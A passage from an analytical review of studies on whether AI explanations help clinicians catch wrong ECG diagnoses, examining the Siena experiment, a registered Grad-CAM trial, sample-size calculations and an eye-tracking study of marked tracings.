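When an explanation changes the two acceptance rates, accuracy changes by

$$\Delta\text{accuracy} = p\,\Delta a - (1-p)\,\Delta b$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an explanation makes readers accept 6 percentage points more of the right advice and 6 points more of the wrong advice. If the model is right 70% of the time, readers' accuracy rises by 0.70 × 6 − 0.30 × 6 = 2.4 points. The gain is 5.4 points if the model is right 95% of the time and zero if it is right half the time. In all three cases, the share of wrong advice that readers catch falls by 6 points.

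Average accuracy makes an explanation look better as the model improves. Across 1,000 tracings read by the 95% model, clinicians who see the explanation give 57 more right answers on the 950 correct predictions and 3 fewer on the 50 wrong ones. With this model, accepting right advice 1 percentage point more often would offset accepting wrong advice 19 points more often. Accuracy also counts every mistake equally, although sending a patient home with an infarction is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary blood test.

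Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this point in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. If people cannot tell right advice from wrong at all, their expected accuracy still rises steadily as they follow more of the AI's advice, as long as the AI does better than chance. An explanation can therefore improve accuracy just by persuading people to follow the AI more often. The gap between *a* and *b* widens when readers get better at telling right advice from wrong, but it stays the same in the 6-point example.

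They also describe two hypothetical explanations for an AI that is right in seven cases out of ten. Both raise the reader's accuracy from 50% to 60%. With the first, she follows three predictions, all of them right, and rejects seven, including all three errors. With the second, she follows nine and rejects one that is right, so she catches none of the errors.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a result much like the 6-point example. Written explanations raised overall appropriate reliance (following right advice or overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The data are compatible with a modest change in either direction. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that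 explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

The formula is exact only for two choices. With more, a reader can reject a wrong prediction and still give a wrong diagnosis, as the fellows in Brno did in about a quarter of the cases with wrong advice. Accuracy is then *p* times the share of right answers after right advice, plus (1 − *p*) times error detection. The model's errors still get little weight when they are rare.

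### Trust and agreement are different outcomes

How often readers agree with the AI is even less informative than their accuracy about whether they catch wrong predictions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers a model that is right in two thirds of cases and people who follow it in two thirds of cases. Their accuracy is 100% if every prediction they reject is wrong, but only 33.3% if every prediction they reject is right. In the table of invented readings, agreement rises from 69% to 76%, but those percentages don't show whether the additional agreement was with right or wrong advice.

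A trust rating is a less direct measure of error detection because it concerns the system as a whole. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people follow a particular piece of advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on the system followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour.

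In the same experiment, people who used the AI's explanations more tended to express more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence expressed less. A display that prompted doctors to recheck the ECG tracing, which is the underlying evidence here, might well help them catch errors and still score poorly on a trust questionnaire.

Schemmer and colleagues measured trust and both ratios in one experiment. They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then with a model's advice, and half of them also saw the words that had influenced the model highlighted in colour. The highlighting raised the share of wrong first answers that participants corrected from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline significant gain (p = 0.05). The share of right answers they kept against wrong advice did not change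 significantly (71.9% to 69.5%). Trust was also nearly the same, at 4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it on a seven-point scale, so the questionnaire alone would not have shown the change in behaviour.

Schemmer and colleagues conclude that the participants weren't simply following more advice, because that would also have significantly lowered the share of right answers they kept. The experiment is too small to support this conclusion. The reported test implies a margin of error of about 8 points, so the true change in that share could be anywhere from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 5.

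Other studies found clearer trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations with examples corrected more of their wrong answers than those who saw explanations based on features alone. But they kept fewer of their right answers against wrong advice than participants who saw no explanation. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that the opposite trade-off can occur with cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they accept advice. These can reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. If a study reports only one of the two ratios, either kind of intervention can look like a clear success.

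### Design choices that can change the answer

Two competent studies of the same heatmap could reach different results even if both measure the right outcomes, partly because they allocate readers differently. In a within-reader comparison, every clinician reads some tracings with explanations and some without, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Researchers should swap which set of tracings has explanations for half the readers, in case one set is harder. Carry-over can still make the explanations look less useful than they are, because a doctor who learns from several heatmaps to check lead aVL may keep checking it when the heatmap is gone. A between-reader comparison avoids this by showing each clinician tracings only with explanations or only without, but it needs more readers because a few strong ones in one group can distort the result.

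It also matters whether readers give an answer before they see the AI's. The two ratios require this first answer, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis' review collected one. But people who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) raises the possibility that experts pay less attention to advice after working out the case themselves. Schoeffer and colleagues add that many real decisions involve no separate first answer. An ECG that comes with the machine's reading already printed on it is one example. A study that shows the AI's reading first is closer to that situation. It can still compare error detection with and without explanations, but it can't show which readers would have been right on their own.

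Some studies, including the ECG experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, show readers the advice, let them answer, and only then show the explanation. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the advice, but it also gives readers another look at the tracing. A reader who then catches an error may have been helped by the explanation or by the second chance to think. Having just committed to an answer could also make readers less willing to change it. A control group given the same second chance without an explanation would separate the explanation's effect from these other two.

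Seven of the 22 reviewed experiments used simulated AI, whose invented errors may not resemble a real network's. An experimenter might pair a tracing with a plausible but wrong diagnosis, while a real network might misread a tracing because of electrical noise that a doctor would spot at once. Explanations written by a specialist may also be more coherent than a model's. Schemmer and colleagues used a real model with an accuracy of 86%, but chose the reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. The model therefore produced both the errors and the coloured words, and only the frequency of errors was artificial.

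If a model is right 95% of the time, 20 tracings will contain about one error, which is far too few to measure how well readers catch errors. Small studies can also give misleading results by chance. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI is right in seven of ten cases, a person who follows seven of its ten recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of scoring higher than the AI.

Researchers therefore usually include many more errors than clinicians would normally see, and readers may notice and become more careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Putting the acceptance rates from a study with 50% wrong advice into the accuracy formula and setting *p* to 0.95 assumes that readers behave the same way when errors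 are rare. They probably become less vigilant, so such studies may overstate how many errors doctors would catch in practice.

The first cases readers see can affect how they judge later ones. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites work by Nourani and colleagues showing that people rely on a system more, and make more errors, when they see its strengths before its weaknesses. In Cabitza and colleagues' ECG experiment, the first five of 20 tracings all had correct advice and a correct explanation, which the researchers intended as protection against a bad first impression. This resembles practice, where a doctor who starts using a good model will mostly see it succeed. But the five good explanations may have taught readers to trust the explanations as well as the advice, which could have made later flawed explanations more persuasive.

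The most important design choice may be how to pair explanations with predictions. An explanation can be flawed when the prediction is right and sensible when the prediction is wrong, and Raees and Papangelis mention an extension of Schemmer and colleagues' scheme that tracks explanation quality separately from whether the prediction is right. If an experimenter attaches nonsensical explanations to every wrong prediction and good ones to every right prediction, readers will soon treat nonsense as a sign of error, and explanations will seem to improve error detection. If the experimenter instead makes explanations flawed equally often for right and wrong predictions, readers can't use explanation quality to tell whether a prediction is right.

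Cabitza and colleagues gave wrong advice for 30% of their 20 tracings and flawed explanations for 40%, so at least two tracings had correct advice with a flawed explanation. Real models differ in how much more often their explanations look odd when the prediction is wrong. Researchers can measure this difference before recruiting any readers by having specialists rate a model's explanations without knowing which predictions were right.

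## The Siena experiment with 44 readers and written explanations

The fullest test of explained ECG advice took place at the University Hospital of Siena in Italy. Cabitza and colleagues asked 44 doctors to diagnose 20 tracings with help from a simulated AI, which gave a diagnosis and then a few lines of text justifying it. The text barely changed how often the doctors were right. But it made doctors who had first written down their own diagnosis more willing to switch to the AI's, even when the AI was wrong. A companion paper, *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), covers the same doctors' trust in AI and their opinions of the explanations.

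### A cardiologist in place of the AI

The readers were 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists. A cardiologist chose 20 tracings from ECG Wave-Maven, an online collection whose own diagnoses served as the correct answers. Five were simple, nine were of medium difficulty and six were difficult. The simulated AI was wrong about six of the 20. The researchers set its accuracy at 70% because similar readers had scored slightly lower in an earlier study.

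The same cardiologist wrote the explanations, but the readers believed that the AI had generated them. The explanation for one diagnosis of atrial fibrillation was that the P waves were absent and the QRS complexes irregular. A reader can check both signs on the tracing, and together they nearly define the diagnosis. The explanation for a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) listed low voltages in the lateral leads, a vertical electrical axis and slight ST elevation. A reader could find all three and still be unsure of the diagnosis, because each has many other causes.

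Eight of the 20 explanations were wrong or not fully relevant to the tracing. The researchers note that an explanation can fail because it doesn't fit the tracing or the advice, or because its reasoning is poor, but they don't say how many of the eight failed in each way. The type of failure matters because a reader would probably notice a description of the wrong rhythm sooner than a bad conclusion drawn from real signs.

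The researchers randomly assigned 21 readers to a human-first group and 23 to an AI-first group. Human-first readers saw the tracing with a short case description and typed a diagnosis. They could revise it after seeing the AI's diagnosis, and again after seeing the explanation. AI-first readers saw the AI's diagnosis beside the tracing from the start, gave their own, and could revise it once, after seeing the explanation. On the explanation page, readers could keep their previous diagnosis, adopt the AI's or type a new one.

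### Accuracy before and after the explanation

The table shows average accuracy at each step, with 95% confidence intervals. The novices appear to be the residents, and the experts the specialists.

| Group | Step | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-first | Tracing only | 45% ± 8 | 66% ± 5 |
| Human-first | After the AI's diagnosis | 63% ± 5 | 68% ± 5 |
| Human-first | After the explanation | 67% ± 5 | 69% ± 4 |
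| AI-first | With the AI's diagnosis | 83% ± 3 | 82% ± 5 |
| AI-first | After the explanation | 82% ± 3 | 82% ± 5 |

Most of the improvement in the human-first group came from the advice, which raised the novices' accuracy by 18 points. The explanation added another 4. Each tracing is worth 5 points, so 4 points is less than one extra correct diagnosis per novice. For the experts, the explanation added 1 point, or one extra correct diagnosis for every five experts. The explanation did not improve accuracy in the AI-first group.

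Across both groups, the effect of explanations on accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.081), but Cabitza and colleagues describe it as medium to large (effect size 0.55). Their measure, the rank-biserial correlation, compares the ranked improvements with the ranked declines, and in its usual form it leaves out readers whose accuracy stayed the same. It can therefore be large when a modest number of readers each read just one more tracing correctly. The percentages in the table are a better guide to how much the explanations helped.

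The explanations may not have caused even the 4-point gain, because the experiment had no control group that looked at the tracing again without an explanation.

The lack of any gain in the AI-first group is also less informative than it seems, because these readers had already accepted or rejected the AI's diagnosis in their answers before they saw the explanation. A hospital display would more likely show the diagnosis and explanation together, but no reader in Siena first saw them that way. A doctor who sees both at once has no earlier answer to defend, so the explanation might sway her more, toward a right or wrong answer.

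### One experiment in several papers

Both 2023 papers report "1352 responses" without defining a response. If every reader had answered at every step, the human-first group would have given 21 × 20 × 3 = 1,260 diagnoses and the AI-first group 23 × 20 × 2 = 920, for a total of 2,180. Counting only some of the steps wouldn't give 1,352 either, because each reader had 20 tracings and any complete count would be a multiple of 20. Some readers may have skipped tracings, or the figure may include answers to other questions.

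The later paper *Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of combining doctors and AI in four medical studies by the same group. The ECG study had 44 readers from Siena, 20 tracings from ECG Wave-Maven and a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. The paper's count of 1,300 judgments does fit, because it is exactly the number expected if, for every tracing, each human-first reader gave a first and a final answer and each AI-first reader gave only one.

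The 44-reader experiment seems to appear again in *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), which covers 330 clinicians in four studies of knee scans, ECGs, X-rays and endoscopy. The four studies in *Five Degrees of Separation* had 14, 44, 16 and 256 participants, which also adds up to 330. *Painting the black box white* (Cabitza, Cameli and colleagues, 2022) is an earlier conference version of the trust results. Anyone who finds these papers separately could mistake them for several experiments that confirm one another.

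The study also has less evidence on wrong advice than its number of responses suggests. The 44 readers each saw the same six wrong diagnoses, so at most 264 final answers show how they dealt with an error. These answers are not independent, since one unusually convincing error would affect all 44 readers. The readers were also a convenience sample, recruited through the hospital by a senior contact. Cabitza and colleagues put the study at Level 5 on a ten-level scale of evidence that their group uses. That level is for single studies in which real practitioners read past or simulated cases outside the clinic.

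### Fewer right answers survived wrong advice

The accuracy figures combine two changes in the human-first group. With explanations, readers corrected more of their own wrong answers when the advice was right than they had after the advice alone, but they also kept fewer of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues report that both changes were statistically significant. They call the ratio that rose "relative beneficial over-trust" and the one that fell "relative beneficial distrust".

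Readers would behave this way if the explanations had made the advice more persuasive without making its errors easier to see. Their accuracy could still rise because they had more opportunities to gain from right advice than to lose from wrong advice. *Five Degrees of Separation* gives enough figures to estimate roughly how many opportunities of each kind they had. The human-first readers' first answers were right in 54% of cases and matched the AI's diagnosis, which they had not yet seen, in 61%.

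Let *r* be the share of all cases in which the first answer and the advice were both right. The reader was then right and the AI wrong in 0.54 − *r* of cases, and both gave the same wrong diagnosis in 0.61 − *r*. Both kinds of case have to fit into the 30% with wrong advice:

$$(0.54 - r) + (0.61 - r) \le 0.30, \quad \text{so} \quad r \ge 0.425$$

Readers therefore had a right first answer and wrong advice in at most 11.5% of cases, or about 48 of the group's 420. They had a wrong first answer and right advice in between 16% and 27.5% of cases, or 67 to 115. The evidence that explanations led readers to abandon right answers comes from no more than about 48 answers, given by 21 people about six tracings. The result should be taken seriously, but there are too few answers to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

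The same calculation shows that the AI gave wrong advice mostly on harder tracings. Without help, the human-first readers were right in at most 38% of the cases where the AI would be wrong, and at least 61% of the others. Readers were probably less sure of themselves on the harder tracings, and so easier to persuade. An AI that made its mistakes on tracings doctors find easy might do less harm, with or without explanations.

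Overall error detection could still have risen or fallen, because it also counts readers whose first answer was wrong. Cabitza and colleagues have another ratio for cases where the first answer and the advice were both wrong, but mention no significant change in it for the ECG readers. Neither 2023 paper reports accuracy separately for right and wrong advice.

Cabitza and colleagues also write that the AI changed the diagnosis in about 15% of ECG cases, and that just under half of these changes led to a mistake. This is hard to reconcile with the human-first group's accuracy, which rose from 54% to about 66% with the AI's support. If only 15% of the answers changed, a net gain of 12 points would require nearly all of the changes to be improvements. The researchers may have counted the changes differently, but their figure is not a reliable estimate of how often the AI misled readers.

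### Seeing the AI's diagnosis first

The order of presentation made a much larger difference than the explanations did. AI-first readers were right in about 82% of cases, compared with 66% for human-first readers after they received advice. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), with an effect size of 0.90, where 1 would mean that every AI-first reader was more accurate than every human-first reader. The AI-first group also did better than the AI, which was right in 70% of cases.

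Cabitza and colleagues did not expect this, because earlier studies with laypeople had suggested the opposite. They suggest that doctors who have committed to a diagnosis defend it when the AI disagrees and become complacent when it agrees. Doctors who see the AI's diagnosis first may examine it as a first impression, or even try to outdo it. The researchers also suggest that doctors, unlike laypeople, are used to computer readings. These ideas are plausible, but the experiment did not test them.

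The result also implies that the AI-first readers were surprisingly good at catching errors. Even if they were right in every case where the AI was right, those cases account for only 70 of their 82 percentage points. The other 12 must have come from the 30% of cases with wrong advice, so their error detection was at least 40%. If they were right in only 95% of the cases with right advice, their error detection was a little over 50%. Yet the human-first group, reading the same tracings without advice, was right in at most 38% of the cases where the AI would be wrong.

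Taken at face value, these figures mean that starting with a wrong diagnosis did not harm the AI-first readers and may even have helped them. That would be remarkable, because in the Brno experiment, wrong proposals shown alongside the tracing made the fellows less accurate than they were alone. A wrong diagnosis might help by giving the reader something definite to test. For example, a doctor who reads "atrial fibrillation" and looks for P waves may find them, and then notice how they relate to the QRS complexes.

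But the two groups may also have differed in skill. The researchers describe them as equivalent in expertise, but the AI-first readers never diagnosed a tracing without the AI, so nobody can check how good they were without it. A 16-point gap would be a lot to put down to chance in groups of this size. The uncertainty still matters for the comparison of errors, because the confidence interval on the 82% is 4 points either way, which becomes about 13 points either way when applied to the 30% of cases with wrong advice.

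How readers entered their answers may also have contributed. Human-first readers had to type a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, and someone had to judge whether their wording matched the reference. A reader who typed an incomplete version of the right diagnosis and kept it might have scored zero, while an AI-first reader could adopt the AI's complete diagnosis. This could widen the gap on tracings with right advice, but not on those with wrong advice.

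*Five Degrees of Separation* includes a third arrangement, in which readers never see the AI's diagnosis. The software compares it with one doctor's reading, and if the two differ, a second doctor gives the final answer. The researchers simulated this by drawing pairs of readers at random from their data. It was right in 63% of ECG cases, less often than either group with advice or the AI alone. The same arrangement had the best results in the researchers' other three studies. Showing the advice first also beat the human-first order in the knee-scan study (84% against 77%). But advice first beat every other arrangement only in the ECG study, perhaps because many of its readers were still in training.

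The paper also reports a score of 0.84 for the ECG readers' "appropriate reliance", meaning how well they judged when to follow the AI. The score's definition depends partly on whether readers became more or less confident after seeing the advice. The Siena questionnaire did not collect confidence ratings at each step, so the researchers cannot have calculated the score as they define it. Nor does the score mean that readers caught 84% of the errors. A simpler figure from the same table points to considerable overreliance. After receiving support, readers agreed with the AI in 78% of cases, but the AI was right in only 70%. Readers therefore agreed with wrong advice in at least 8% of cases, which is more than a quarter of the cases in which the AI was wrong.

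Despite the results, Cabitza and colleagues recommend the human-first order when a hospital introduces an AI system, and again at regular intervals. They reason that only a recorded first answer can show whether the system is correcting its users or misleading them. A hospital could follow this advice for a few weeks a year and print the AI's reading on the tracing the rest of the time.

### Trust rose, but the explanations may not be the reason

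The readers rated their trust in AI support for ECG reading before the first tracing and again after the last. Novices' trust rose significantly (p = 0.004), while experts' trust did not (p = 0.407). The two groups started at similar levels, but novices finished with significantly higher trust than experts (p = 0.009). The order of presentation had no detectable effect on final trust (p = 0.787), although its effect on accuracy was the largest in the experiment.

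Readers also rated how comprehensible, appropriate and useful each explanation was. The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.80 to 0.86), so the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. This score correlated strongly with readers' final trust (0.71) but only weakly with their initial trust (0.27). Novices gave the explanations higher scores than experts.

The researchers infer that readers judged the explanations on their merits, since readers' initial attitude to AI had little relation to the scores. They also infer that good explanations then built trust. The first inference is reasonable, but the second is harder to establish because every reader received both advice and explanations. A novice who saw the AI identify diagnoses she had missed might well have come to trust it more and think more highly of everything it displayed, including the explanations.

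Cabitza and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice. In the conference version, they still conjectured that the explanation was "probably the main factor" in the rise in trust. The journal version, *Painting the Black Box White*, more cautiously calls the explanations an important contributing factor, but this is also a conjecture. To test it, they would have needed a group that saw the same advice without explanations and gave the same two trust ratings.

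### Readers did not mark down the wrong explanations

The ratings suggest that readers mostly could not recognise a bad explanation, which might otherwise have warned them that something was wrong. In the journal version, correct explanations scored slightly higher than wrong ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.791, effect size 0.06). Scores also did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

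The conference version has different figures for the same comparison, with p = 0.399 and an effect size of 0.15. The two versions differ more on how an explanation's correctness affected how often readers changed their diagnosis. That effect was 0.33 in the conference version, large enough to matter if real, but only 0.07 in the journal version. Neither was significant. The later analysis also considers whether the advice was right, but the researchers don't say why the earlier numbers changed. Neither version is a reliable guide to the size of the effect.

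The wrong explanations were also concentrated among the harder tracings, which confounds correctness with difficulty. None of the five simple tracings had a wrong explanation, compared with four of the nine medium ones and four of the six difficult ones. Readers may have missed mistakes because they couldn't read the tracings themselves, and might have spotted the same kind of mistake on easier ones. Difficulty could also have exaggerated any difference in the scores by making explanations of hard tracings seem less clear. Twenty tracings are too few to separate the effect of difficulty from that of correctness.

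The wording of the questionnaire may also have contributed to the result. The researchers told readers that an appropriate explanation was one that related to the advice and was plausible and correct *with regard to* it. If the AI diagnosed an infarction in a patient with pericarditis and cited the raised ST segments, a reader who realised that the diagnosis was wrong could still fairly rate the explanation as appropriate, because raised ST segments are a standard reason for diagnosing an infarction. High ratings for explanations of wrong advice therefore don't prove that readers believed the advice.

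After seeing the explanations, readers changed their diagnosis significantly more often when the advice was right than when it was wrong (p < 0.001). Of the four combinations of advice and explanation, only right advice with a correct explanation led to a significant increase in changes. Readers' ratings of the explanations did not differ between right and wrong advice, so they may have been relying on the tracing and their own knowledge instead.

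Readers also changed their diagnoses more often when the explanations had higher quality scores (a correlation of 0.57). The correlation was 0.52 for changes from wrong to right and 0.39 for changes from right to wrong, and only the first was statistically significant. The researchers take this to suggest that good explanations persuade people mainly for the better, but the experiment is too small to show that two correlations this close differ.

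### The white-box paradox

Cabitza and colleagues' central concern is what they call the "white-box paradox", in which explanations meant to help people use a black-box model (one whose workings users can't inspect) have no effect or make decisions worse. *Painting the Black Box White* uses the term more narrowly, for cases where an explanation that readers find clear and reassuring misleads them. The title refers to the researchers' view that such explanations are a further output describing the model's original output. They can also be wrong, and they don't make the model transparent.

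Suppose a doctor looks at a tracing with very small P waves and correctly writes "normal rhythm". The AI's reading is atrial fibrillation. She hesitates but keeps her answer, because she thinks she saw P waves. She then reads in the explanation that there are none. She looks again, finds the waves hard to make out and switches to the AI's diagnosis. The explanation repeated the AI's mistake in more detail, at the point where she was least certain, without giving her any new information about the patient.

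This account predicts the drop in relative beneficial distrust seen in Siena, and that drop is the best evidence for the paradox on ECGs. The accuracy figures support it less, because accuracy was flat or slightly higher with explanations, and the lack of a clear effect is not a paradox. The evidence that explanations lowered accuracy comes from the other half of the same paper, in which radiologists read knee scans with heatmaps.

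The researchers also suggest that explanations mislead people by giving them false confidence. The ECG experiment has no confidence ratings, so it can't show whether that happened. A doctor could defer to a detailed explanation while feeling less sure than before, perhaps because she assumes the machine has measured something she can't see.

The design may have made the explanations more persuasive than a real model's would be. A cardiologist wrote them in cardiologists' language, and the first five tracings all came with correct advice and correct explanations, so readers had no early sign of how unreliable the rest would be. All six wrong diagnoses and all eight flawed explanations fell among the last 15 tracings, which means that 40% of the AI's diagnoses in that group were wrong and more than half of its explanations were flawed. Few hospitals would keep a system that unreliable. The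 readers also knew that they were taking part in an exercise and couldn't harm a patient, which may have made them check less carefully.

Flawed explanations may also have misled readers when the AI was right. The researchers report that changes from a right diagnosis to a wrong one were especially associated with misleading explanations of correct advice. In these cases, the reader and the AI could have agreed on the right diagnosis before the explanation led the reader to change it. But as few as two tracings may have paired correct advice with a misleading explanation, so the finding could be due to a couple of badly worded explanations.

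## Experiments that mark the ECG tracing

The doctors in Siena read their explanations as text, but some products colour the tracing itself. Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™*, part of the company's PMcardio software, uses a darker blue to shade the stretches that mattered most to the prediction. It also scores each lead's influence by removing that lead and measuring how the prediction changes. The company recommends the shading to triage nurses and emergency physicians, among others. Very few researchers have tested whether such marks change what a reader does with a wrong prediction.

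### A trial of Grad-CAM highlights

*Effects of AI and Explainable AI in Myocardial Infarction Detection* (Bauer, 2025) is a registered trial close to one that Riek and colleagues could have run. Physicians and medical students first diagnose a set of ECGs without help. For a second set, the survey software randomly assigns each participant to see either a model's predicted probability of infarction alone or the probability with Grad-CAM highlights on the tracing. Most ECG studies lack a group that, like the first, sees the model's prediction without an explanation.

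Bauer planned to run the trial from 8 October to 10 December 2025. The registry entry contains no results, and none appear to be public almost ten months after the planned end. The entry dates from just before the start, so it doesn't show whether the trial went ahead as planned.

The design avoids two weaknesses of the Siena experiment. The advice comes from a real AI system, and everyone reads some tracings unaided, so the researchers can check whether the two groups were equally skilled to begin with.

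The second round uses new tracings and shows the prediction from the start. The trial can therefore compare error detection between the groups, but not the two ratios that depend on a first answer. Readers can choose only infarction or normal, which makes the results easy to analyse but removes a large part of the clinical problem, because a doctor who correctly suspects pericarditis cannot record it.

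### When moving closer to the model is a mistake

The two primary outcomes are accuracy and "alignment with AI advice". Readers estimate the probability of infarction for each tracing, and Bauer measures alignment as the distance between their estimate and the model's:

$$d = |q_{\text{reader}} - q_{\text{model}}|$$

A smaller distance means closer alignment. The table applies this to two patients, with invented numbers. The model gives both a 90% probability of infarction, but only the first patient is having one.

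| Patient | Reader's estimate without highlights | Reader's estimate with highlights | Distance from the model | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infarction | 60% | 85% | 30 points, then 5 | 40 points, then 15 |
| No infarction | 60% | 85% | 30 points, then 5 | 60 points, then 85 |

The highlights increase alignment by 25 points in both patients, but they move the reader towards the truth in the first and away from it by the same amount in the second. An average over all tracings would count both changes as closer alignment, however often the model was wrong.

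The distance between the two estimates also doesn't show whether the reader accepted the diagnosis. If the model's estimate of the chance of infarction is 55% and the reader's is 45%, the estimates are only 10 points apart but probably on opposite sides of the decision. Estimates of 95% and 65% are 30 points apart, but both favor a diagnosis of infarction.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found opposite effects of this kind in 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 medical students, on a task other than ECG reading. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The AI was right in 73% of cases, so the net effect works out to a gain of about 3.3 points, which hides the loss in cases where the AI was wrong.

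Bauer could separate the two effects without collecting more data. For every tracing, the trial should already record the reader's answer, the model's prediction and the correct diagnosis, which is enough to calculate how often each group accepted wrong predictions. The planned secondary outcomes include false positive and false negative rates, but these don't distinguish an infarction that the model also missed from one that the model detected and the reader dismissed.

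For the group with highlights, Bauer also plans to measure what percentage of the leads readers choose are ones the AI highlighted. This only makes sense if the highlights differ between leads, and Grad-CAM doesn't produce such highlights for every network. A doctor who suspects an infarction of the front wall would look at V2 and V3 even if they weren't highlighted, so the highlights may not cause all of the overlap. To find out how much they cause, the researchers could score the choices of the group without highlights against the same maps.

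### How many wrong predictions the trial would need

Bauer planned about 130 observations and about 50 people per group. The two figures don't quite match, perhaps because the larger one allows for dropouts. The registry field for the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is blank. The entry also doesn't give the number of tracings or the number of wrong predictions, which matter as much as the number of people.

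Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong predictions without highlights and 50% with them. That would be a serious harm, and a trial should have a good chance of noticing it. By convention, a good chance is 80% power, meaning that four out of five such trials would find a statistically significant difference. The standard formula gives the number of independent judgements of wrong predictions needed in each group:

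$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5)}{(0.5 - 0.4)^2} \approx 384$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, though. Some readers trust the model and others are sceptical, so a second answer from one reader adds less information than an answer from someone new. If the correlation between a reader's answers is 0.1, and each of 50 readers judges *m* wrong predictions, their 50*m* answers are worth

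$$\frac{50m}{1 + 0.1\,(m - 1)}$$

independent ones. This reaches 384 when *m* is about 30. A model that is right 90% of the time makes 30 mistakes in 300 tracings, far more than most busy doctors would read for a study.

The correlation of 0.1 is a guess, and the number of wrong predictions each reader needs to see depends heavily on it. About 12 would be enough at a correlation of 0.05, but no number would be enough at 0.15, because 50 readers could never supply more information than 333 independent answers. Recruiting more readers greatly reduces the number each needs to see. If the 130 observations are all separate people, split evenly into groups of 65, each reader would need only about 13 wrong predictions at a correlation of 0.1.

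A smaller trial could still detect a larger effect. With 50 readers per group and six wrong predictions each, as in Siena, the trial would have the same 80% power if acceptance rose from 40% to about 54%. A null result would not rule out a smaller rise that still did considerable harm.

All these figures ignore variation between cases. Both groups read the same tracings, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, but the effect of the highlights could still vary from one error to the next. They might expose one error by colouring an obvious wobble in the baseline, and make another more convincing by colouring a raised ST segment. Adding readers wouldn't solve this, because they would all judge the same errors. If the effect of the highlights had a standard deviation of 15 points across errors (another invented figure), the power of the trial with 30 wrong predictions would fall from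 80% to about 60%.

### Marks that drew the eye

Without Bauer's results, the nearest evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers marked the tracings themselves. In *Tell Me or Show Me?*, a study presented at a workshop, Grundgeiger, Dering and colleagues (2025) tested 23 physicians at the University Hospital of Würzburg in Germany. Each physician diagnosed nine ECGs: three plain, three with the segments relevant to the diagnosis marked in colour, and three with a full written diagnosis. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers told the physicians that the help came from a very good but not perfect algorithm, although the help was always correct.

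| | Plain tracing | Marked segments | Written diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 56% | 66% | 80% |
| Share of viewing time on the relevant segments | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Feeling of autonomy (1 to 5) | 3.48 | 2.89 | 3.20 |

The marks clearly changed where the physicians looked, but their effect on the diagnosis was less certain. The 10-point gain in accuracy over the plain tracing was not statistically significant, while the 24-point gain from a written diagnosis was. The accuracy figures cover 21 people with three tracings per condition, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit of the marks. Grundgeiger and colleagues also found no correlation between the time physicians spent on the relevant segments and their accuracy. Looking at a segment only helps a reader who can interpret it, and these physicians averaged about four years' experience.

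Although the marks were in the right places, many physicians described them as distracting and hard to ignore, and some had trouble following their usual routine for reading an ECG. The evidence against a false alarm is often outside the marked area, like the flat ST segments in the opposite leads of the 25-year-old with chest pain. In Würzburg, the share of viewing time spent on the rest of the image fell from 69% to 50%. The physicians had no time limit, so they may have looked at the rest for as many seconds as before, but a doctor in an emergency department might not.

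Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis. The other nine split five to four between the marks and the plain tracing, but the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which got five.

This study showed readers either marks or a diagnosis, never both, so the marks did not explain any advice. It does show that correct advice isn't always enough, since the physicians scored only 80% when the right diagnosis was printed next to the tracing, with half credit for incomplete answers. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest that some physicians rejected the diagnosis because they couldn't find the signs that supported it, and that adding marks to the text might help.

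### Adding marks to a correct diagnosis

A larger experiment with 58 physicians tried that combination. Physicians saw a diagnosis with or without marks on the tracing, either from the start or after reading the tracing alone. The figures are provisional because they come from OwnYourAI's *AI-Supported Electrocardiogram Interpretation*, a company's summary of a preregistered study. The summary doesn't name the researchers, but the conditions look like an extension of the Würzburg ones.

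| Display | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing only | 57% | 85 seconds |
| Diagnosis from the start | 75% | 86 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks from the start | 76% | 101 seconds |
| Diagnosis after own reading | 70% | 57 seconds |
| Diagnosis and marks after own reading | 78% | 65 seconds |

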